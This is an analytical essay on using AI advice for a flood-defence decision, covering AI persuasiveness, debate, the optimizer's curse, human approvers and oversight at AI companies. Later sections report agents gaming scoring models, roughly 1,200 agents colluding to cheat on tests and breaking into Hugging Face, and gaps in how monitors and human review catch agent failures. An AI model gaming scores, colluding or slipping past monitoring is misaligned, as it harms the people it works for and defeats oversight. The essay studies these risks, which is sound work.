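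There is good evidence that AI systems are very persuasive, whether or not what they write is true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal, discuss it by text with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In a further study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had a non-political chat, those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21p more on average, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more.

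Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. How strongly people suspected a partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

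The study concerned political opinions, which often have no right answer, and most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. An engineer assessing a dyke has more training and time than the participants had. But the members of a board that signs the contract the same week are in much the same position as the participants, and the later fading helps them little.

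Advocates of debate can fairly reply that nobody was arguing against the AI system in these conversations. An opponent would have an incentive to point out the false claims that listeners missed. Carro and colleagues' results support this, because people became more accurate when two systems argued but not when one argued alone.

Rhetorical tricks can still sway people when a second AI system argues the other side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was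 right. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so those in ordinary debates may be weaker.

Speaking order mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Those who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. The people who cited physical evidence may just have been more careful readers, but the board could easily direct its members' attention to that kind of evidence.

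If the board uses debates, it should hold both sides to the same short length and run each debate in both orders. It should also require each side to name something that a person can inspect, as system B did with the inlet drawings. The members can then send an engineer to inspect it before they decide who won. If neither side can name anything, the members have little to judge by except which side wrote better.

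## Picking one option when the assessments are unreliable

Once the simulations, trials and debates are over, the water board's engineers will have a score for each plan, and every score will be partly wrong. If they choose the plan with the highest score, it will usually turn out worse than its score, even if the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this tendency its name.

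### The optimizer's curse

In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0. Someone assesses each one, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. The errors are as likely to be negative as positive, but picking the highest score tends to select an option that was overestimated. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so whoever picks it will be disappointed by that much on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

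This can happen even when the options aren't equally good. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winning plan scores at least as high as the plan that is truly best, and its true value is no higher, so its score minus its true value is at least as large as the best plan's. That difference averages zero for the best plan, so it averages zero or more for the winner.

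To see how large the effect is for the board, suppose the plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²). If *m* is the average highest value among *N* draws from a standard bell curve, the best-looking of *N* plans scores *m*√(1 + *s*²) on average. Real differences between plans account for 1/(1 + *s*²) of the variance in the scores, and on average the same fraction of the winner's lead is real, so the winner's true value averages *m*/√(1 + *s*²). For 10 plans *m* is 1.54, and for 100 it is 2.51.

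| Number of plans | Typical error (*s*) | Average score of the best-looking plan | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.77 |

When *s* is 3, nine-tenths of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Asking the system for 100 plans instead of ten raises the true value of the pick from 0.49 to 0.79. Keeping the ten plans and cutting the typical error from 3 to 1 raises it to 1.09. AI systems can easily produce more plans, but here the board gains more from better assessment.

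The top-scoring plan is still better than the average plan in every row, so the curse alone is no reason to avoid it. But the board may believe the score and skimp on pumps or emergency plans because it expects the plan to be worth 7.9.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options are far apart in value. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −1, 0 and 1, each estimated with a typical error of 1. The best option had the highest estimate 73% of the time. The average disappointment was 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from 0.22 after a consultant pointed out a mistake in their simulation.

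Shared errors also weaken it. If the flood model underestimates the river's flow in a severe storm, it may overstate the safety of all 100 plans about equally. An error that favours no plan over another doesn't change which one wins, but the board would still overestimate how safe the winner is.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the engineers would have expected of the plan before assessing it. In the bell-curve case this means moving each score towards the average:

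adjusted score = average + (score − average)/(1 + *s*²).

If the errors are equally large for every plan, this adjustment lowers the winning plan's score but leaves that plan in first place. If the errors differ in size, the adjustment can change the order. Suppose the average is 0, a plan with an untried gate scores 3 with *s* = 2, and a plan for an ordinary dyke scores 2 with *s* = 1. The gate plan's score becomes 3/5 = 0.6 and the dyke plan's becomes 2/2 = 1.0, so the board should prefer the dyke.

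A reader of the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made the same point with an example about boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The labels on nine other boxes could be off by nearly 20 in either direction, and the highest of these was 60. All nine boxes held 45 coins, so the box labeled 60 held fewer than the box labeled 50.

The hard part is knowing the average and the size of the errors. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) point out that this kind of analysis is sensitive to its starting assumptions, arguably most of all after someone has picked a winner. They designed a variant for online experiments at Meta that is meant to depend less on those assumptions. In a 2026 version of the paper, Mudd and five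 co-authors report that the variant beat existing methods in simulations and in tests there.

The board could estimate *s* by scoring the same plans with a separately built flood model. If the two models' errors are independent and about equally large, the correlation between their scores is 1/(1 + *s*²), which is also the fraction of each plan's lead to keep. A correlation of 0.1 would mean *s* is about 3. If the models share errors, the correlation will be too high and the engineers will shrink the scores too little.

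The engineers also need to shrink towards the right average. The system simulated a very large number of plans and kept 100. If it used the same flood model to select them, all 100 have already benefited from lucky errors, and the engineers should shrink towards the average of all the plans it simulated. If it simulated a million plans and *s* is 3, the best-looking one would score about 15 and be worth about 1.5.

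A simpler precaution is to judge the winner on new data. *SAGE* (2026) describes a system that improves the instructions given to language models over several rounds. In each round, the system kept the candidate with the highest measured gain and counted that same measurement as progress. The paper reports a total gain of 29.4%, calls this figure optimistically biased, and adjusts it downward. Measuring each winner again on new data would have avoided the bias.

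The best amount of correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes estimating a winner's value accurately from minimising regret, the loss from not having picked the best option. The board needs an accurate estimate when it sets its emergency budget, and needs to minimise regret when it picks a plan.

### Rare large errors and exploited ones

All this assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are on a bell curve. Errors have *heavy tails* when large ones are much more common than on a bell curve. Suppose *s* is 1, but one plan in fifty also triggers a bug in the flood model that adds 20 to its score, whatever its true value. Among 100 plans, there is an 87% chance that at least one triggers the bug, in which case a plan that triggered it will come first. The table gives the average true value of the pick.

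| Rule | Without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of 10 scores | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Highest of 100 scores | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Drawn at random from the ten highest of 100 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With the bug, having more plans makes the result worse because there are more scores the bug could inflate. Halving every score, the right correction for ordinary errors, would not help, since the same plan would still come first. Engineers who knew about the bug would read a score of 21 as 1 plus the 20 points added by the bug, and would halve the 1 to 0.5. A plan with an ordinary score of 3 would shrink to 1.5 and rank higher. The board should therefore treat an implausibly good score as a reason to look for a mistake.

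*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two general results for errors that are independent of the options' true values. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, demanding ever higher scores eventually produces options no better than average. If the errors have light enough tails, higher scores keep leading to better options, as long as better options exist. The paper also examines two reward models, which are AI models that score other models' answers. Their scores mostly looked light-tailed.

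That is only mildly reassuring, because Kwa and colleagues think errors probably depend on the true values in practice. They describe a case in which options close to average get noisy scores and all the others get exact ones. Almost every extremely high score then belongs to a near-average option, even though none of the errors are heavy-tailed. This could happen with flood plans if the model is accurate for familiar designs but erratic for strange, mediocre ones.

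Errors become more dangerous when the system that generates the options can learn which errors improve an option's score. The water board's system can do this when it adjusts its plans to lower the damage the flood model predicts. Engineers who measured *s* on ordinary designs would shrink the scores of such plans too little.

Selection can do similar harm without any learning. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used small scoring models to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. They treated another model's scores as the truth. In some runs, the true quality of the pick rose and then fell as the sets grew. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one such turning point. To find that point they needed a sample of true scores, which the board does not have for the worst storm.

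Picking the highest-scoring option from a limited set is still safer than training a system to maximize the score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, the winning score grows only slowly with the number of options. This limits how inflated the winner's score can become, but an option with a moderately inflated score can still be bad.

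The best defence is probably to score the final plans with a model that the generating system could never test its plans against. Several such models would be better than one, but they may share errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several scoring models reduced this kind of exploitation but did not eliminate it.

### Ratings that change between sessions

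When no model can score a plan, the board may ask experts to rate it, but their ratings also contain errors. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. Each session included six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper. Zhang and colleagues used the same published idea both times without telling the researchers.

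The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10. This could easily be chance (*P* = 0.12), so the study is weak evidence that standards drift in one direction. It is much better evidence that individual ratings are noisy. The researchers' consistency was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. A change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating of one idea could not be confidently distinguished from noise. The weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same.

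After the first session, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the researchers' ratings and used it to select the ideas for the second. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea that each researcher rated in both sessions gained more. No gain remained after subtracting each researcher's change on that idea. The corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement, partly because each researcher rated only one idea twice.

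The board can copy the design by slipping the same old plan into every rating session. If that plan's rating rises by a point, the other ratings from that session are probably too high as well. This shift does little harm when members rank plans they rated on the same day, but it matters a great deal if the board approves every plan rated above 7.

### Which rule to use

Choosing the design with the highest score after shrinkage gives the best average result when the errors are of ordinary size and the engineers know roughly how large they are. This method favours familiar designs, because the engineers will shrink the score of an untried design the most. If an untried design could be much better, running a trial to reduce its *s* is fairer than rejecting it.

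Accepting any plan that passes a threshold makes sense when there is a clear standard to meet and little benefit in exceeding it. It also saves effort, because the engineers can stop at the first plan that passes. Ben-Haim suggests choosing the option that could withstand the largest errors and still meet the requirement. In a simple case, this is the option with the largest margin over the requirement after dividing by *s*. If the board needs only an average plan, worth 0, the gate plan gets 3/2 = 1.5 and the dyke plan 2/1 = 2, so the dyke is safer. If it needs a plan worth 1.5, the gate plan gets 0.75 and the dyke plan 0.5, so the gate is safer. This method doesn't require guessing the average. But a threshold does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. With such errors, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues shows that raising the threshold worsens the results of someone who picks at random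 among the options above it.

Drawing lots among the plans that pass is best when the engineers cannot tell those plans apart, or suspect that something has inflated the top scores. If *s* is 3, a plan drawn from the ten highest-scoring of 100 has an average value of about 0.55, compared with 0.79 for the top-scoring plan, so the board loses 0.24 by drawing lots. If *s* is 1, it loses more than twice as much. Once a supplier's plan is in the draw, the supplier also gains nothing by exploiting the model for a few extra points. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some research grants by lot among proposals that reviewers judged good enough. But families may find it hard to accept losing their village because of a draw.

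The *quantilizer* uses a similar draw but starts from a different set of options. It ranks options from a trusted source, such as plans that human engineers would draw up, and picks at random from the top tenth, or whatever fraction its users choose. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of such a system trying to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

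Suppose one in 1,000 of those human plans has a disastrous flaw that the flood model scores as a great strength. The highest-score rule would pick that plan whenever it was on the list. A random draw from the top tenth of 1,000 plans would pick it 1% of the time, because it would be one of 100 plans in that group. This is ten times the risk of drawing from all 1,000, and drawing from a smaller top fraction would raise the risk further. The protection disappears if the plans come from a system that has learned to exploit the model, since flawed plans may then fill most of the top tenth. A trusted source will also contain few of the unusual designs that make AI systems worth consulting.

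Khalaf and colleagues tested a softer version that can pick any option but favours those with higher scores. In an artificial test where the scores were misleading only for the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned version did about 10% better than picking the highest-scoring of about 50 answers. If higher scores always meant worse answers, picking at random would be better than favouring high scores.

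For a choice as costly as the board's, assessing the plans in stages is usually best if there is time. Suppose a cheap assessment of all 100 plans has a typical error of 3, and a thorough one has a typical error of 1. The engineers could thoroughly assess the ten plans that scored highest on the cheap assessment, then combine the two results for each. If the errors in the two assessments are independent, the plan they pick will be worth about 1.6 on average. Thoroughly assessing all 100 plans would raise this only to about 1.8, at ten times the cost. Thoroughly assessing ten plans chosen at random would give 1.1.

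A thorough assessment would add much less if it relied on the same flood model as the first one. The ten finalists should also include one or two lower-ranked plans of a different kind, in case the first assessment scored them too low. After picking a plan, the board can build it in stages, starting with the parts that several good plans share. This takes longer, and it does not work for schemes that protect nobody until they are complete.

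Finally, the board can reject all the plans, and should do so if the best adjusted score is below the value of its fallback. If *s* is 3, the plan that scores 7.9 is worth 0.79 on average, and there is about a 20% chance that it is worse than an average plan. Suppose that repairing the old dykes and asking again in five years is worth 1 on the same scale. The repair is then the better choice, even though the plan's unadjusted score is nearly eight times as high. The fallback's value has to include the risk of a severe storm during those five years, while the town still relies on the old dykes. The board should decide what would make it refuse before it sees any scores, because people find it harder to hold back once an AI system has suggested an answer.

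## Whether a human approver improves the decision

Once the water board has picked a plan, the chair still has to sign it. She can make the decision safer by stopping a bad plan, but she can also stop a good one by mistake. If good plans greatly outnumber bad ones, rejecting a few good plans can do more harm than she prevents by stopping the bad ones.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a machine picks the right option with probability *p*. The approver replaces a share *c* of its wrong picks with right ones, and a share *f* of its right picks with wrong ones. The final choice is then right with probability

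*p* + *c*(1 − *p*) − *fp*,

so she improves accuracy only if *c*(1 − *p*) is greater than *fp*.

An AI system that is right 90% of the time makes 100 errors in 1,000 choices. An approver who corrects 30% of those errors fixes 30. If she also overturns 5% of the 900 right choices, she adds 45 errors, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

Equivalently, *c*/*f* must exceed *p*/(1 − *p*). If the machine is 90% accurate, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong pick as a right one. The table shows how the same approver affects decisions when the machine is more or less accurate.

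| Machine's accuracy | *c*/*f* needed to break even | Accuracy with this approver (*c* = 30%, *f* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 82% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

The approver improves decisions when the machine is mediocre and worsens them when it is good, although her own ability is the same in every row. In practice her ability may also fall as the machine improves, because its errors become rarer and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

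Spotting an error is also easier than correcting it. If the chair rejects a bad plan and then approves another bad one from the same spreadsheet, her rejection does not increase *c*.

The answer can change when some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose that 95 of the machine's 100 errors do 1 unit of harm each and the other five do 50 each, for a total of 345. Each right pick that the approver overturns adds 1 unit. If she catches 30% of both kinds of error, she prevents 103.5 units of harm and adds 45, so the total falls to 286.5 even though the decisions become less accurate. But if she catches 30% of the minor errors and none of the serious ones, the total rises to 361.5. At that rate for minor errors, she breaks even if she catches about one in fifteen of the serious ones. The board should therefore ask which errors the chair is likely to notice. She may well spot a misplaced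 pump and miss a storm forecast that is wrong for the whole valley.

A wrong refusal may also do little harm. If the chair can only send a plan back for another month's work, each wrong refusal causes a month's delay, and stopping one disastrous plan is worth many such delays.

All this applies only if there is a right answer. The choice between the homes and the historic quarter falls under the test for reserved decisions instead, so people make it no matter how accurate the machine is.

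### What happens when people have the last word

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covers 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. The combinations did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*g* = −0.23).

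The results behind this average varied as the break-even condition would predict. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI system when people were better than the AI system, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI system was better. The losses were in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed signs of a gain. Comparing a team with the better of its two members is a strict test, since people may not know beforehand which one is better. But it is the right test for a board that has good evidence about its flood model and wonders whether the chair should be able to overrule it.

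A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found a similar gap in medicine. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written its prompts carefully, while the doctors wrote their own, so part of the gap may reflect skill in prompting. In a later trial with 92 doctors on managing patients' care, those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

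Doctors have also worked with AI on real patients with good results. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues divided more than 105,000 women between ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, and screening with AI. The AI system marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading. The trial shows that AI can direct radiologists' attention to the cases that need it, but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group was screened by AI alone.

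In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. The average judge should therefore have overridden it less often, but a ban on overrides would have lost the improvements made by the best judges.

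People can also choose in advance which decisions to leave to a machine, so that nobody has to review each one. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model a person who sorts cases by the features she can see, then either decides a case herself or hands it to the machine without checking the result. They prove that the machine that is most accurate alone may lead to much worse decisions overall than one designed for the cases it will receive.

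Suppose half of the engineers' decisions are about ordinary dykes, which they get right 95% of the time, and half are about new gates, which they get right 60% of the time. Machine A is right 90% of the time on both. Machine B is right 75% of the time on dykes and 98% on gates, so its overall accuracy is lower, at 86.5%. If the engineers make the dyke decisions and leave the gate decisions to a machine, the combined accuracy is 92.5% with machine A and 96.5% with machine B. This works only if the engineers know which cases they are better at. As Greenwood and colleagues note, someone who cannot tell two cases apart has to treat them alike, even if the machine would do well on one and badly on the other.

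### Automation bias among experts

An approver may accept a machine's answer despite having seen evidence against it. This tendency is called *automation bias*, and experience does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard risk categories with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

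For the very experienced readers, who were the best in the study, *c* is 46% and *f* is 18%. By the break-even condition, even they would improve a machine's decisions only if it were right less than about 72% of the time. The laboratory setting probably made them look worse than they are, since nobody's health depended on their answers and neighbouring risk categories can be hard to tell apart.

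*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an older study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool, possibly because they assumed unmarked areas were safe. A tool that helps weak readers may therefore worsen the judgment of the people an organisation would choose as approvers.

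Warning approvers that AI can sway their judgment may not prevent it. In one experiment that Requarth recounts, people wrote essays on disputed topics with biased autocomplete suggestions, and their opinions moved towards the suggestions whether or not the researchers had warned them. In another, people who knew more about AI were more confident in their answers to law-school admission questions but worse at judging how well they had done. Neither experiment tested experts checking work in their own field, and Requarth says nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI to see how their thinking changes. Until someone does, approvers have little reason to trust their feeling that they are thinking for themselves.

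### Loss of skill

Approvers learnt to recognise bad plans by making plans themselves, and they may lose the skill once a machine makes all of them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight such growths (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

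All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of six percentage points within months would be alarming. But the study did not assign patients at random, and those examined without AI after the change may have differed from those examined before. Even with the AI system switched on, the doctors found growths in only 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than before it arrived. I therefore suspect that something other than skill had changed, such as the mix of patients or how busy the centres were. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the whole drop.

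The water board could have its engineers design a few stretches of dyke without the system each year. The engineers would keep some practice, and the board could compare their work with the system's every year. The unaided designs will sometimes be worse, so the engineers should choose stretches where a mistake is easy to repair.

### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that could not otherwise justify using an unreliable algorithm can say that the algorithm only advises an official, who makes the decision. Green proposed that agencies show, before adopting a system, that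 it suits the task and that there is evidence the planned oversight works. The public could then review this justification and reject it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

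In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. They also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had done too little to supervise its drivers. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that rarely required her to act, which people do badly.

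If the flood plan fails, the chair could be in the same position, because she will have signed it and the supplier can say that a human approved everything.

Green's demand for evidence seems right to me. But hardly any organisation has measured how well its approvers perform, with or without AI, so a strict version of his rule could block a system that is much better than the process it would replace. The agency should have to compare the new system with the existing process.

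The board also has reasons to keep an approver who lowers accuracy slightly on average. It does not know *p* exactly, and *p* can change with a software update that the board doesn't notice. In the table, the same approver lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points if the machine is right 90% of the time and raises it by 5.5 if the machine is right only 70% of the time. Keeping her raises accuracy on average if the chance of the lower figure is above 1.5/7, or about 21%. She may also know something missing from the system's data, like the peat under the dyke.

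If the chair has to explain the plan to the villagers, the engineers may give her a better plan because they know what she will be asked. The formula leaves out this effect on the engineers, which could also make the plan worse. Engineers who expect the chair to catch their mistakes may check less carefully, while she assumes that they have checked everything.

### Human review inside AI companies

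The companies that build AI systems now face this problem with their own agents, which write most of their code and run many of their experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In Apollo Research's November 2026 report, Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives the company a strong incentive to require less input.

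Pistillo and colleagues calculate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. On their reading of OpenAI's reporting, the company escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions. Anthropic has not published its total number of transcripts (records of what an agent did), so they estimated it from the number flagged by AI monitors. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every 1,000, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, which is about one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most 0.0001% of the total.

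In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) summarised an analysis by researchers at Oxford University and SaferAI that put Anthropic's figure at roughly 30 summaries a week. Both counts are tiny, but the estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and "dedicated safety review" leaves out engineers who read an agent's code as part of their ordinary work.

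Most agent activity is harmless and nobody needs to read it, so human review should be judged by how many serious problems it misses rather than by the small share of activity it covers. Suppose monitoring covers 95% of activity, the AI monitor flags 80% of the serious problems it covers, automatic filters pass half of those on to people, and people recognise 90% of the problems they see. People then catch 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 34%, of all serious problems. Even perfect reviewers would raise this only to 38%, whereas filters that passed on 90% would raise it to 62%. The companies have not published the figures outsiders would need to do this calculation. Apollo has tested both companies' AI monitors by planting failures in real agent sessions, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Apollo has an interest in recommending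 more of these tests because it carries them out, but the gap it describes is real.

Some known failures got past every layer of oversight. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office noted that, by the company's own account, an April 2026 incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its evaluation transcripts in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

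Review can also come too late to prevent anything. According to Help Net Security, both companies monitor their coding agents after a session ends, and at Anthropic the risk score may arrive when the code is already in use. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed 50 a week, they would need almost two years, although the company would presumably assign more staff.

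People still make the largest decisions at these companies, but it is unclear which ones the companies have committed to keeping for people however capable the agents become. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering human approval for "certain decisions", without naming them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Naming them would not be enough, since the experts had the final say and still followed their agent's preference 86% of the time. But outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a decision for people unless it said it would.

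### Laws that require a person

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. When the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

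The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. EU data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that their review must be more than a token gesture. Courts have also examined how much the person contributed. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that human involvement had been much more than symbolic when Uber removed drivers from its app for suspected fraud.

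The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's creditworthiness and argued that only the banks made decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the rule would have covered neither the agency, which did not make the loan decision, nor the bank, where an employee was involved. This is close to the distinction between formal and real authority. If the chair always signs the top plan in the spreadsheet, then by the same reasoning the decision would belong to whoever produced the ranking. But Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about them, so it probably would not help villagers who object to a flood plan for the whole valley.

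Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and essential services. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it.

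The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the evidence so far suggests that awareness does little to reduce it. A developer could satisfy much of the article with a stop button, a manual and a warning, without anyone knowing whether the overseer catches errors. Regulators could ask what share of errors overseers catch, and companies have time to start measuring this before the requirements take effect.

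### What makes an approval real

An approver needs enough time to examine what she signs. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software selected the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests. An approver who needs two minutes per page would need ten hours to review a 300-page plan. A board that gives her half an hour should either ask her to check a specific part of the plan or stop describing her signature as a review.

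Managers can supervise only so many workers, and in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) raise the same problem for people who supervise AI agents. They say organisations need to know how many agents one person can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes. They expect the number to depend on the task, and suggest stricter controls where an action cannot be undone. Nobody has a general figure, so a company would have to find its own by giving reviewers more agents and recording when the reviewers begin to miss things.

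An approver should have some information that does not come from the system she is judging. At AI companies, agents submit code with an explanation of what they did and why, and Help Net Security reports that reviewers tend to accept the explanation. Agents' earlier code and tests also become the standard for judging later work, so a mistake they make consistently may start to look normal.

Independence can be very hard to achieve. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how three outside investigators from METR, a research nonprofit, relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They judged it "completely infeasible" to read everything themselves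 in the time they had. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. A model from another company might have been safer, and the investigators could have read a random sample of records themselves to see what the model had missed.

An approver can write down her own view before she sees the recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people stop and think, for example by having them decide first or wait for the AI system's answer. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they just saw a suggestion with an explanation. But they liked the designs less, so an organisation that chooses software by asking approvers what they prefer may choose a design that leads them to accept more wrong suggestions.

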